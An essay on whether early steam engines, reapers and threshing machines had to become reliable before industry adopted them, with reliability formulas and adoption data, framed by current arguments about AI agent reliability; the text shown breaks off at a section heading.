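# Did steam power, electricity and computing have to become reliable before industry adopted them?

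## The claim and how history could test it

Steam engines, electric power and computers are the standard examples of a general-purpose technology, which is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. None of them spread quickly. Steam engines pumped water out of British mines for most of the eighteenth century before they drove many factories. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not supply most of the driving power in American factories until about 1920. Electronic computers date from the 1940s and took decades to become ordinary business equipment. Historians and economists have attributed these delays to fuel prices, the cost of the machines, the need to rebuild factories around them, and a shortage of people who knew how to run them. Another possible explanation is that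 the early machines failed too often.

That explanation now appears regularly in arguments about AI. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, described a "march of nines" to Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in which each step from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent reliability takes the same amount of work. *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* puts the reliability required for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9 to 99.999 percent. The historical claim behind such arguments is that earlier technologies transformed industry only once they had become far more reliable than their prototypes. A prototype here means the first working version, before sustained commercial use.

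### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence runs together three claims that call for different evidence:

- The trend claim: reliability rose as the technology spread.
- The necessity claim: industry could not have used the technology widely without that rise.
- The jump claim: adoption accelerated sharply when reliability crossed a particular level.

The history of the threshing machine, which knocks wheat grain out of its husk, helps separate the effect of reliability on adoption from the effects of availability and price. An English patent mentioned such a machine in 1636, but British farmers made little use of one until the late 1700s, and American farmers until the early 1800s. Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, looked for the reason in *Why did we wait so long for the threshing machine*. Michael Menzies of Scotland patented a machine in 1734 that imitated the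 swing of a hand flail, but the violent motion soon broke it. A machine tested in 1753 snapped off the ears of wheat and barley instead of cleaning them. Another, in the late 1770s, bruised the grain, which lowered its price. Cheap models were on sale throughout, and Crawford concludes that better reliability, more than lower cost, eventually persuaded farmers to use the machines.

This is the necessity claim, and the trial reports support it fairly well. The same history doesn't support the jump claim, because farmers adopted threshing machines about as gradually as inventors improved them. Crawford found no date at which adoption turned upward and no single design that took over the market. Andrew Meikle built a successful machine in Scotland in 1786, Joseph Pope built a popular American one in 1820, and the Pitts brothers improved on the type in the 1830s.

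The trend claim is the weakest of the three because it is true of nearly every machine that stays on sale for fifty years, and would be even if reliability had no effect on adoption. Adoption can itself make machines more reliable, since sales pay for better workshops, more users find more of the faults, and local mechanics learn the repairs. Cyrus McCormick's firm made and sold more than 5,000 mechanical reapers in 1859, but according to Rhodes (2016), in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, it brought in the gauges, jigs and single-purpose machine tools of modern manufacturing only after a family quarrel around 1880. Both trends may also have a common cause. More accurate metalworking makes machines cheaper as well as more dependable, so new buyers may be responding to the lower price.

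The shape of an adoption curve doesn't settle the question either. The number of users of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The steep part is the take-off. The economist W. W. Rostow used the same word in 1960 for the sudden start of sustained growth in a whole economy, but a technology can take off without much change in the economy. A steep stretch will appear even when reliability improves steadily and no level of it is special, as long as users need different levels of reliability and most need a level near the middle. To establish the jump claim, one has to identify the level that mattered, show that the technology reached it shortly before the take-off, and rule out whatever else changed in those years.

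### What reliability is, and what it is not

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a machine or system does its job, under stated conditions, for a stated time or task. A car that starts on 99 of 100 winter mornings has a reliability of 99 percent for that task in that weather. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, adds that the interval can be hours, operating cycles or distance, and that the conditions include the maintenance the machine receives. A figure such as "95 percent reliable" therefore means very little without the conditions and the time or task. For example, the reaper made by Obed Hussey, McCormick's rival, drew complaints that it clogged in damp grain, so its reliability depended on the weather.

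Mean time between failures is the average running time from one failure to the next. A home internet router that freezes four times in 2,000 hours has a mean time between failures of 500 hours, but it can fail sooner than that. If failures occur at random and at a constant average rate, the probability of running for *t* hours without one is e^(−t/M), where *M* is the mean time between failures. The router's chance of running 500 hours without freezing is therefore e^(−1), or about 37 percent.

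Neither measure takes account of how long a repair lasts. Availability does. It is the share of time that a system is able to work:

availability = uptime / (uptime + repair time)

An office lift that runs for 98 days and is then under repair for two has an availability of 98 percent. In *Availability*, a short NASA guide, Adams (2016) distinguishes a version that counts only repair time as downtime from an operational version that also counts routine maintenance, waiting for parts and administrative delay. The operational version better reflects what a factory owner experiences. When a replacement part had to come from a distant foundry, the wait could easily take longer than the repair.

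A machine can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a flimsy pump breaks down every 100 hours on average and takes an hour to mend, while a sturdy one breaks down every 1,000 hours and takes 100 hours to mend. The sturdy pump has a 99 percent chance of completing a ten-hour shift without a failure, compared with 90 percent for the flimsy one. But the sturdy pump is available only 91 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the flimsy one. The flimsy pump suits a mine with room to let water collect for an hour or two, while a hospital that needs suction through a ten-hour operation is better off with the sturdy one. The space in the mine is a buffer, meaning anything that absorbs failures so that work continues, such as a reservoir, a battery, a spare machine or a human checker.

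Two further qualities are often called reliability. The first is regularity, which is how steady the output is while the machine runs. An engine that never cuts out but turns its shaft in lurches has excellent availability and poor regularity. Whether the lurching counts as a failure depends on the job, since the same engine can be perfectly good for pumping but useless for spinning fine thread.

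Safety is how rarely failures injure people or destroy property. A toaster that often fails to heat is unreliable but quite safe, while an electric heater that works every time is dangerous if it stands too close to the curtains. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that engineers and sociologists confuse safety with reliability, and that this is harmful because raising one can lower the other. They cite the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although its landing legs and software both performed to specification. As the spacecraft descended, the unfolding of the legs produced stray signals, which the onboard software treated as touchdown, and it shut off the engines. Historians therefore cannot take a fall in the number of deaths from a machine as proof that it had begun to fail less often.

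### Many parts, one system

Most industrial machines need many parts to work together, which makes the whole machine less reliable than its individual parts. If *n* parts must all work, and each works with probability *p*, the whole works with probability pⁿ. Ten parts at 99 percent each give 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. A hundred such parts give 37 percent, and getting back to 90 percent would require each part to reach about 99.9 percent. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces the rule to the German team that built the V-1 missile in the Second World War. Engineers sometimes call it Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, an early figure in reliability engineering.

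NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* sets out the rule's two assumptions, that the parts fail independently and that the first failure brings down the whole. Designers can avoid the second assumption by adding spares. If two machines each work 90 percent of the time and either can do the job alone, both will be down only 1 percent of the time, provided that their failures are independent. But failures are often not independent. Dulac and colleagues cite an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on one flight because mechanics had left the same kind of seal out of each.

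Makers can improve every component and still produce less reliable machines, if the machines grow more complicated faster than the components get better. Users can also make a system much more reliable without any improvement in the technology, by keeping a spare.

### When it pays to switch

How reliable must a machine be before a sensible user gives up the old method? Let each successful job be worth *v*. Let each failure cause a loss *L*, over and above the missing value of the job: spoiled material, idle workers, an angry customer. Let the machine cost *c* to run per attempt, and let the old method yield a net gain of *b* per job after its own expenses. If the machine succeeds with probability *p*, its average net gain per job is

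pv − (1 − p)L − c

The user should switch when this is at least *b*. Gathering the terms in *p* gives

p ≥ (b + c + L) / (v + L)

The right-hand side is the reliability threshold, the level below which the user does better to stay with the old method.

Suppose a job is worth 10, the running cost is 1 and the old method yields 4. If a failure costs 40, the threshold is 45/50, or 90 percent. If a failure costs 990, it is 995/1,000, or 99.5 percent. Either user might instead hire a checker who catches most of the bad work before it does harm. If this cuts the loss per failure to 10 and raises the running cost to 2, the threshold drops to 16/20, or 80 percent.

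| Loss per failure | Running cost | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 75% |
| 40 | 1 | 90% |
| 490 | 1 | 99% |
| 990 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 10, with a checker | 2 | 80% |

The machine is the same in every row, but the reliability threshold depends on the use as well as the technology. Neither steam nor electricity therefore had a single level of reliability to reach. As a machine improves from 75 to 99.5 percent reliability, it becomes worth having for one group of users after another, and total adoption climbs gradually. A sudden jump needs special circumstances, such as many users sharing nearly the same threshold, reliability rising sharply within a few years, or each new user lowering the threshold for the next, for instance by giving a repair shop enough business to open nearby.

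Rearranged, the formula gives the highest failure rate a user can tolerate, (v − b − c)/(v + L). The numerator is the advantage a flawless machine would have over the old method, and the denominator is the difference in value between a success and a failure. The greater the advantage, the more failures the user can tolerate. Suppose a machine is 88 percent reliable, and our user with a loss of 40 requires 90 percent. If wages rise and the old method yields 3 instead of 4, the threshold falls to 88 percent and the user buys the machine, even though it has not improved. Higher running costs raise the threshold. If the old method still yields 4 but expensive fuel brings the machine's cost to 7 per job, the threshold is 102 percent, and the user would not buy even a perfect machine.

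Under the formula, anyone who switches for good reason has a machine whose reliability is above their own threshold. "It became reliable enough, and then people adopted it" is therefore true of every technology that sold on its merits, including those whose reliability never changed. The necessity claim has content only if reliability had to rise substantially, and if that rise, rather than a change in wages, fuel prices or running costs, led users to switch.

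Crawford observes that people avoid rare disasters even when this means giving up some expected gain, and that they expect a machine to match the quality of hand work even where the savings would make up for a poorer result. Both habits push real users' thresholds above the formula's. A reader of the essay suggested instead that unreliability is only another cost, since a farmer could pay for enough maintenance to keep a flimsy machine going. The formula allows for this, because maintenance raises both *c* and *p*. Crawford replied that farmers around 1800 hardly had this option, because it was very hard to get a broken machine repaired.

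### Paul David and the reaper

The model for this reasoning is the economist Paul David's 1966 study of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut standing grain. Hussey sold his first reaper in 1833, but the first wave of popular acceptance came only in the mid-1850s (Olmstead, 1975, *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*). The traditional explanation was the Crimean War, which cut off Russian grain and drove up the price of wheat. David looked at the size of farms instead. A reaper costs its owner about the same each year whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, and it saves some wages on every acre. The yearly cost divided by the saving per acre gives the smallest farm on which the machine pays. With invented figures, a reaper that costs $20 a year and saves 50 cents an acre pays on farms of 40 acres or more. If wages rise until it saves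 80 cents an acre, it pays on farms of 25 acres or more.

David argued that most American farms were smaller than the threshold until the mid-1850s. Farms then grew larger as grain production moved to the flat, fertile Midwest. The threshold fell at the same time, because railroad building there drew workers away and made labor more expensive relative to machines. Reliability plays no part in this account. David assumed that the reaper did not change significantly in technical terms between 1833 and the 1870s.

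Alan Olmstead attacked that assumption. He called the reaper of the 1830s a "crude, heavy, unwieldy, and unreliable prototype", and it took a long series of changes to produce the well-engineered machine of the 1860s. The early sales that Rhodes reports fit this account better than they fit one in which a finished invention waited for larger farms. The McCormicks sold only one reaper in the 1830s, and the dissatisfied customer returned it. Cyrus McCormick sold two in 1840 and later admitted that they were not much use. Hussey's sales collapsed the same year, after an attempt to improve his machine made it worse. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that farmers noticed how well the reapers worked.

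Olmstead also objected to the threshold itself. Farmers shared reapers, so the relevant acreage was everything one machine could cut in a season, whoever owned the fields. Twenty years later, *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode 1995) supported this with a large body of new data on early buyers, a surprising number of whom had small farms. Local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaping services had made the farm-by-farm calculation invalid. Sharing could also invalidate a reliability threshold calculated for a single user, since neighbors can split the cost of a breakdown as well as the purchase price.

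Pomfret (1976), in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, came closest to weighing the explanations against each other. He added the actual distribution of farm sizes to David's model, so that some farms fell above the threshold for adoption and others below it. The extended model reproduced the S-shaped spread of the reaper in Ontario between 1850 and 1870. Improvements in the machine's design explained most of the spread, followed by larger operations and then by changes in the prices of labor and machinery. Design includes more than reliability, and Pomfret's ranking applies to one province over twenty years. Still, his result shows that the model can include changes in the machine, and that David's answer depended a good deal on treating the machine as fixed.

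### Five tests

The argument over the reaper turned on a small number of factual questions. The same ones can be put to steam, electricity and computing.

1. How reliable was the early version? The best evidence is a log of stoppages or the outcome of a trial, for a stated job. Makers' accounts need care. The McCormick company spent decades advertising that its reaper had worked well in 1831, and by Olmstead's account the notion of a machine born fully developed hardened into accepted history. If the early version already did its first job dependably, the necessity claim is in trouble for that job, though it may hold for a more demanding one.

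2. When did reliability improve, and by how much? A tenfold gain in mean time between failures before wide use would support the claim. The same gain after wide use would suggest that adoption brought the reliability. The measure has to stay the same throughout, because a rise in availability may come from quicker repairs, and a fall in accidents may come from better safety practice.

3. When did adoption accelerate? Totals for a whole country can hide the answer, since a technology may fill one industry decades before it enters the next. A mine, a cotton mill and a bank have different losses from a stoppage and so different thresholds. If reliability was the obstacle, users with little to lose from a failure, or with good buffers, should have come first.

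4. What else changed at the same time? Fuel, wages, the price of the machine, the layout of factories and the supply of skilled people all enter the calculation, either through the threshold or through the cost of making the switch. Places that had the same machine but different prices are especially useful here. If adoption followed cheap fuel from county to county, reliability cannot explain the pattern by itself.

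5. What reasons did users give? Letters, farm journals, trial reports and company minutes record what buyers complained of and what they asked for. People do not always know why they act, and a buyer who is haggling will find fault with anything. But if reliability held an industry back, those who declined to buy should have mentioned breakdowns at least as often as they mentioned the price.

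## Pumping engines in the mines, 1698–1775

Industry first used steam power to pump water out of mines. By the end of the seventeenth century, British miners were digging well below the level at which water would drain away by itself, and they relied on horses, waterwheels and gangs of men to lift it out. Men and horses were expensive and often had to rest. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and promoted it in *The Miner's Friend* (Savery, 1702), which described a Cornish mine where pumping by hand cost 42 shillings a day and the men had to rest for at least a third of their shift. Savery reckoned that a mine had to own ten or twelve horses to keep two pumping at all hours. A steam engine could therefore stop fairly often and still compare well with men and horses.

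### Savery's engine

Savery's engine had a boiler, two closed copper vessels, and connecting pipes and valves, but no piston. The attendant let steam into one vessel to drive out the air, then shut off the steam and ran cold water over the outside. The steam inside condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed water up a pipe from the bottom of the mine into the vessel. The attendant then let in fresh steam, which forced the water up a second pipe. One vessel filled while the other emptied, so the water flowed continuously.

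The atmosphere can support a column of water only about 34 feet high, and Savery counted on little more than 20 feet of suction, so his engine had to stand underground, close to the water. Steam pressure had to lift the water the rest of the way, which took one extra atmosphere for every 34 feet. Savery promised that each engine would raise water 60 to 80 feet, and proposed to set engines one above another in deeper mines. The engine also burned a lot of fuel, because much of the fresh steam condensed on the cold vessel and the water before doing any work.

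The metalwork could not stand the pressure that high lifts required. According to John Desaguliers, a lecturer on natural philosophy quoted in Ewbank's *A descriptive and historical account of hydraulic and other machines*, Savery raised steam in London to eight or ten times the pressure of the air. The steam melted ordinary solder and blew open several joints, and Savery had to resolder all the joints with a harder solder. His boilers had no safety valve. Desaguliers fitted one to an engine of this type, but an untrained man hung the weight at the far end of the valve's lever to build up more steam. Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, lists the explosion that followed among the engine's fatal ones.

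The same design was dependable when raising water only a short height. Savery built an engine at Campden House in Kensington in 1712, and a gardening book of 1717, cited in the Science Museum Group's *Copper plate engraving of Savery's single engine*, reported that the place had not lacked water since. *Age of Invention: Sweet on Savery* points out that other engines of his design worked for decades, especially in continental Europe.

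A mine 240 feet deep needed three or four engines in a chain, and all of them had to run. If each of four engines can run 90 percent of the time and their failures are independent, the whole chain works only 66 percent of the time. The lowest engine also stood about 20 feet above the water, so a long stoppage could flood it.

Savery's prospectus includes a dialogue with a skeptical miner. Three of the miner's questions are about parts wearing out, corroding or burning through, and one is about the price. Savery answers that the boilers will last for years unless somebody deliberately wrecks them. He wrote both parts, but an inventor looking for customers would hardly have raised these doubts unless mine owners already had them.

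Savery's engine therefore partly supports the claim that steam power had to become reliable before industry adopted it. Burst joints kept the engine out of deep mines, but its short suction lift and high fuel consumption would have been drawbacks there even if the joints had held. Mine owners also did not have to wait for someone to make it reliable, because another inventor found a way to pump water without high-pressure steam.

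### Newcomen's engine

Thomas Newcomen, a dealer in iron tools from Dartmouth, saw on visits to the tin mines how much it cost to pump with horses. He and his assistant John Calley, a plumber, worked on an engine for ten years, according to *Short Description of the Fire- and Air-Machine at the Dannemora Mines* (1734) by Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who knew both men and built engines in England. The first Newcomen engine for which there is firm evidence started work near Dudley Castle in Staffordshire in 1712, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Raising water by fire*. Savery's patent was broad enough to cover Newcomen's engine, so Newcomen had to go into partnership with Savery.

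A heavy timber beam rocked on the wall of the engine house. From its indoor end hung a piston in an open-topped cylinder, and from its outdoor end hung the rods that worked the pumps down the shaft. Each cycle had four steps:

1. The weight of the pump rods pulled the outdoor end down and raised the piston, while steam from the boiler filled the cylinder below it.
2. The steam valve closed and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum.
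3. The atmosphere pressed the piston down, which lifted the pump rods and the water.
4. The steam valve opened again. The new steam drove out the spent water and air through one-way valves, and the piston rose for the next stroke.

Atmospheric pressure did the lifting, so the steam itself needed hardly any pressure. The Dudley Castle cylinder was 21 inches across, with an area of about 346 square inches. Newcomen counted on roughly 9.5 pounds of useful pressure per square inch, which gives a pull of about 3,300 pounds. A customer who needed more pull could have a wider cylinder instead of higher steam pressure. Boilermakers of the time could only have managed low pressure anyway, as the Grace's Guide page *Newcomen Engine* notes.

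This made the engine safer than Savery's. A leak during the power stroke let air into the cylinder and weakened the engine, whereas a leak in Savery's vessels let out scalding steam. The boiler and cylinder stood at the surface, out of reach of the rising water.

### How often it broke down

*The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) calls the Newcomen engine "robust, highly reliable" and simple in principle. Its data cannot test this, because they record when people built engines, not how long or how steadily the engines ran. *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen* (Rolt and Allen, 1977) describes the machinery part by part and reports many problems.

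The pipe from the boiler met the cylinder in a joint made of canvas, white lead and sheet lead, bound with cord. The joint often failed because the cylinder shifted under load, yet builders kept using it for years. The boilers had a copper body and a lead dome. If the attendant let the water fall too low, the copper overheated and the seam gave way. The engine at Austhorpe is said to have burned out four of these boilers in four years. Air that came in with the steam gradually stopped the first engines, until Newcomen worked out the cause and added an outlet valve. Some cylinders had to be replaced within Newcomen's lifetime, although Triewald told Swedish customers that a cylinder would be no worse after a thousand years.

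The boilers also produced too little steam. Newcomen fitted a float, called the buoy, which held back the next jet of cold water until the boiler had made enough steam. The engine therefore paused after every cycle. These pauses were not breakdowns, but they limited it to six to ten strokes a minute. With better boilers and a cord that worked the valve from the moving beam, it made 15 or 16. Running faster left a poorer vacuum, so builders cut the load from 9.5 pounds per square inch to 7. Even with the lighter load, an engine making 15 strokes a minute did almost 40 percent more work per minute than one making 8 strokes with the heavier load.

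Engineers dealt with several of these faults quickly. Iron boilers were in use by 1717, and Henry Beighton, another engine builder, had probably eliminated both the buoy and the cord by 1718. According to Grace's Guide, the engine then stayed in use in collieries for about 75 years without major change.

### What a stoppage cost

A pumping engine could be troublesome and still be dependable enough for a mine. Water took some hours or days to fill the empty space at the bottom of a large working, which gave the men time to make a repair. If each new boiler at Austhorpe took two weeks to fit, then at one boiler a year the engine would still have been available 96 percent of the time.

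Builders also made the vulnerable parts easy to reach. The pumps had doors through which men could change worn valves. The lowest valve had an iron loop so that men could hook it from above and pull it up the pipe if water had covered the door.

Mine owners often had little to lose by switching to steam, because they could not mine below the depth that horses could drain. In 1717 the Ridley family of Newcastle agreed to pay £400 a year for the right to use Newcomen engines at a rich coal mine so wet that it had already ruined two wealthy families who drained it with horses. In Cornwall, a writer quoted in *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* said Newcomen's invention let miners go twice as deep as any other machinery had.

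This lowers the reliability threshold a great deal. The user in the earlier example who needed 90 percent reliability would need only 40 percent if the old method yielded nothing and a failure cost 5 instead of 40. But once an engine had opened up deep levels, its owner had more to lose, since a long stoppage could flood them again. Triewald knew of wet coal mines that kept as many as four engines running day and night. When one stopped, the others could at least slow the flooding.

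All this depended on having someone nearby who could repair the engine. In 1753 Josiah Hornblower, from a family of Cornish engine builders, took an engine to a copper mine in New Jersey, with many of the parts in duplicate and some in triplicate. He settled in the district. The engine ran well from 1755 and, rebuilt twice after fires, served until the owners abandoned the mine in the early 1800s. Triewald's own engine at the Dannemora iron mine in Sweden failed. According to the publisher's summary of Lindqvist (1984), *Technology on Trial*, the owners took the dispute to court in 1731 and rejected the engine in 1736. They went back to horses. Rhys Jenkins, who introduced the English translation of Triewald, thought the engine probably failed because too few men could work and repair it. People in Sweden also worried about the country's limited fuel, so comparing the two cases does not isolate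 the effect of having skilled men nearby.

### How the engines spread

British mine owners adopted the steam engine before it had matured. Nuvolari and colleagues count 97 Newcomen engines built by 1733 (about 4 a year), another 442 from 1734 to 1774 (about 11 a year), and 616 from 1775 to 1800 (about 24 a year). The numbers come from a list that John Kanefsky and John Robey began in the 1970s. According to Kanefsky's *Steam Engine Building in the Eighteenth Century* (2024), the list now has more than 2,500 entries for eighteenth-century engines of all types, plus some 200 doubtful ones. The dates are rough because, for 38 percent of the engines, the recorded year is only that of the first known mention, and a colliery engine could have been working for many years by then.

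To measure the speed of adoption, Nuvolari and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the running total of engines in each county with at least ten. The simpler of their two curves is

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

where *N(t)* is the number of engines built by year *t*, *K* is the eventual total, *b* is the year in which the county reached half of that total, and *a* sets the steepness. The time taken to go from 10 to 90 percent of *K* is ln 81 / a, or about 4.4/a. With *a* at 0.1, for example, it is 44 years. Where a lopsided curve fitted better, they used one with an extra parameter for its shape.

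| County | Newcomen engines by 1800 | First engine | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northumberland | 163 | 1718 | 70 |
| Durham | 103 | 1717 | 75 |
| Lancashire | 85 | 1719 | 38 |
| Cornwall | 75 | 1710 | 42 |
| Warwick | 39 | 1714 | 130 |
| Lanark | 26 | 1760 | 36 |

The average was 68 years. Some of the fits are shaky. For Cumberland, the estimated midpoint is 1878, almost eighty years after the data end. But the great coalfields of the north-east clearly adopted the engines over two or three generations, without the sudden jump that a single reliability threshold would produce.

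Royalties probably slowed the adoption of pumping engines at first. After Savery died in 1715, a syndicate called the Proprietors controlled the patent and charged users up to £350 a year until the patent expired in 1733. More engines were built per year after that, which fits this explanation, but the rate is an average over the next forty years, so it doesn't show how soon the increase came.

The price of coal mattered throughout. Nuvolari and colleagues compared counties from 1775 to 1800, controlling for factors such as coal output and the number of waterwheels and mills. Each extra shilling on the price of coal was associated with 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines in a county. Counties with expensive coal had about six fewer engines than otherwise similar counties with cheap coal. Collieries paid the least for fuel because they could burn coal that nobody would buy.

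Cornwall's mines were deep and wet, but coal had to come from elsewhere, and the mines had few engines before 1741. That year the government lifted the duty on coal for the mines, and by 1778 Cornish owners had built more than sixty engines. The engines were much the same as before, though local builders took more care over fuel than builders in the north.

Skilled builders were scarce too. Kitsikopoulos (2017), in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, finds that little more than a dozen engineers built engines between 1706 and 1775, compared with at least 60 in the last quarter of the century. The engineer the Ridleys got for their £400 a year was Calley's son Samuel, aged 16. Until the early 1780s, only four British ironworks could cast iron cylinders. One of them, Carron, opened in Scotland in 1760, and several Scottish counties then took up the engine quickly.

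Builders learned to make better engines by building them. Kitsikopoulos compared 111 records of fuel use with what experts of the time thought a well-run engine should burn. Performance did not improve consistently for 25 years after the Newcomen engine appeared, but then it improved steadily. Fuel use doesn't measure breakdowns, but better builders presumably made sounder joints as well. If so, much of the gain in reliability came after mine owners had begun buying engines, partly because their orders gave builders practice.

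### Why the engine stayed at the mine

The Newcomen engine was little used outside mining before 1775. Kitsikopoulos (2023) reports in *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800* that it came to dominate the drainage of collieries and was used nearly as much as water power in metal mines, but was less common in ironworks and had a trivial share elsewhere. A miller or spinner away from the coalfields had to pay full price for coal, and the engine wasted much of it by cooling and reheating the cylinder on every stroke. James Watt did not remove that waste in a commercial engine until the mid-1770s.

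The engine also ran unevenly. It pulled in only one direction and then waited for the rods to fall, which suited pumping but not turning machinery. From 1743, ironmasters in Shropshire got around this by using a Newcomen engine to supply their waterwheels. When drought left too little water to drive the wheels that worked their furnace bellows, the engine pumped water back up to the pool above the wheel. The wheel turned evenly despite the engine's jerky motion, and it could keep turning on stored water while someone repaired the engine.

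## Steam engines in mills and workshops, 1775–1870

Cotton spinning became a factory industry in the 1770s, and it needed much smoother power than a pumping engine could supply. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, the water frame, drew out a loose strand of cotton between weighted rollers and then twisted it into thread. The fibers came apart if the rollers pulled too hard and stayed in clumps if they pulled too gently. One main shaft drove all the machines in a mill. *The Steam Revolution*, an online history of the engine, explains that the thread came out uneven in thickness whenever the shaft changed speed.

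A waterwheel turned steadily under a constant flow, whereas a Newcomen engine pulled for only half of each cycle. John Smeaton, the best-known British engineer of the day, doubted that an engine's rocking beam could ever turn a shaft as evenly as falling water. Stoppages were also more disruptive in mills than in mines, because every machine in a mill stopped when the shaft did.

### Steam pumps and waterwheels

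Mill owners kept their waterwheels when they first adopted steam. Like the Shropshire ironmasters, they used an engine to pump water back above the wheel, and the stored water served as a buffer.

Arkwright may have tried to do without this buffer. Nevell (2018), in *Power and Innovation*, describes the excavation of Shudehill Mill, which Arkwright and his partners built in Manchester in 1781–83. Thomas Hunt of London supplied its first engine, probably a Newcomen type with a crank and a wooden flywheel. This engine may have driven some of the machinery directly. Nobody knows why it failed, but the excavators suspect that the flywheel did not keep its motion steady enough for spinning. By about 1783 the mill had an engine that pumped water for a wheel 28 feet across.

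Joshua Wrigley, a Manchester engineer, sold a cheaper system based on Savery's old pump. He avoided the high pressure that had burst the joints of Savery's pump, because he only needed to raise water to the top of a waterwheel. One of his wheels was 12 feet across, a height that suction could easily reach. His engine had no piston or accurately bored cylinder, and the wheel worked the valves. The system cost £200 in 1790. The next year James Watt's son visited Manchester and noted that Wrigley had orders for 13 engines. In Yorkshire, at least 35 mills used pumping engines by 1800.

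Using a steam engine to pump water for a waterwheel wasted power at both stages, and owners who could afford a better engine often replaced the arrangement within a few years. At Shudehill the new owners installed a 40-horsepower engine in 1792 that turned the shaft directly, and the builders put its flywheel in the old wheel pit. A nearby mill bought a Wrigley engine in about 1791 and replaced it in 1796. But the arrangement was still being installed more than thirty years after Shudehill first used it. New Islington Mill, which already had a steam engine, added a waterwheel and a Wrigley pump around 1815.

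### Four improvements to the engine

James Watt's separate condenser saved the fuel that a Newcomen engine wasted on reheating its cylinder. It condensed the used steam in a second vessel, which stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, sold engines with the condenser from the mid-1770s and charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal saved. The condenser did not make the engine's motion more even, and the early Watt engines were still used for pumping.

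The crank and flywheel let the steam engine turn a shaft. In 1779 Matthew Wasborough of Bristol patented an engine that used ratchets to produce rotation and a heavy wheel to smooth it. James Pickard, a Birmingham button maker, replaced the ratchets with a simple crank and patented it in 1780. Watt's employee William Murdoch avoided the patent with the sun-and-planet gear, in which a gear wheel on the end of the engine's rod circled another on the shaft. If the two wheels were the same size, the shaft turned twice in each cycle of the engine, so the same flywheel stored four times as much energy as it would have with a crank.

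Watt patented the double-acting cylinder in 1782. Steam now pushed the piston in both directions, so the flywheel no longer had to carry the machinery through half of every cycle. The gain in regularity depends on how much energy the flywheel has to take up and give back:

variation in speed = E / (Iω²)

The variation is the difference between the highest and lowest speeds in a cycle, as a share of the average speed *ω*. *E* is the energy that the flywheel absorbs and returns, and *I* is its moment of inertia, which is larger for a heavier or wider wheel. If the steam pushes on a crank with constant force and the machinery draws power at a constant rate, the flywheel has to absorb about 55 percent of the work done in each revolution in a single-acting engine without a counterweight, and about 11 percent in a double-acting engine of the same power and speed. The same flywheel therefore leaves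 about a fifth as much variation in the double-acting engine.

A flywheel smooths the motion within a revolution, but it cannot hold the speed for long when somebody disconnects a row of machines. In the late 1780s Watt added a governor with two weighted arms that spun with the engine. If the engine sped up, the arms swung outward and partly closed the steam valve. If it slowed, they dropped and let in more steam.

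| Improvement | Date | Fuel economy | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate condenser | Mid-1770s | Large gain | No direct effect |
| Crank and flywheel | 1779–80 | No direct effect | Rotation, with some smoothing |
| Double-acting cylinder | 1782 | Small effect | Large gain within each revolution |
| Governor | Late 1780s | Small effect | Steadier speed when the load changed |

Boulton and Watt sold 278 rotary engines and 171 pumping engines before their main patent expired in 1800. These sales support the claim that steam had to improve before industry could use it widely, at least for driving spinning machines directly. Regularity was the most important improvement for that use, and it took about ten years.

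Most cotton spinners evidently accepted steam engines that ran less smoothly than waterwheels and broke down more often. Malm (2013) collects the evidence in *The Origins of Fossil Capital*. Until the mid-1830s, even the best workshops could not make an engine that ran as smoothly as a wheel. In 1840 an engineering journal reported that factories in Stockport had coupled pairs of engines to the same machinery, but that the motion was still less regular than that of a good wheel. Buyers generally considered yarn from water mills superior throughout the 1830s, and engines broke down more often than wheels well into the second half of the century. Steam still overtook water in the cotton industry sometime between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s.

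### Drought, flood and calm

Mill owners had to consider the supply of power as well as the machine, because drought, hard frost or flood could stop or slow a waterwheel in perfect order. Samuel Greg, whose family owned the large Quarry Bank cotton mill in Cheshire, told a government inquiry in 1833 that the mill occasionally lost a day or a day and a half to floods. In dry seasons it did only three-quarters of its daily work for some weeks, and in ordinary seasons it lost a few hours a day for two or three weeks. At a mill near Bingley in Yorkshire, a dry summer could cut the normal 13-hour working day to six hours.

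If Quarry Bank's dry spell lasted six weeks, at six working days a week, the mill lost the equivalent of nine full days. A steam engine there could have been under repair for nine working days a year without losing more time. The owner could also do some of the engine's maintenance on Sundays, whereas a drought could come at any time and affected every mill on the river. An engine that broke down more often than a wheel could therefore still have higher availability, as long as coal kept arriving and somebody nearby could repair it.

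Wind was worse, because nobody could store it. One windmill ground as much in a single stormy night in 1949 as it had in the previous twelve months (Bottomley 2024, *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*). In 1841 Ipswich, a port in the farming county of Suffolk, had 17 windmills with a combined capacity of about 116 horsepower, all used to grind grain. A miller could wait for the wind, but a spinning mill full of workers could not stop whenever it dropped. In 1846 a steam flour mill opened in the town with about 128 horsepower, more than all 17 windmills combined, and it could run day and night. By 1870 only five of the windmills were left.

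### Was it about control?

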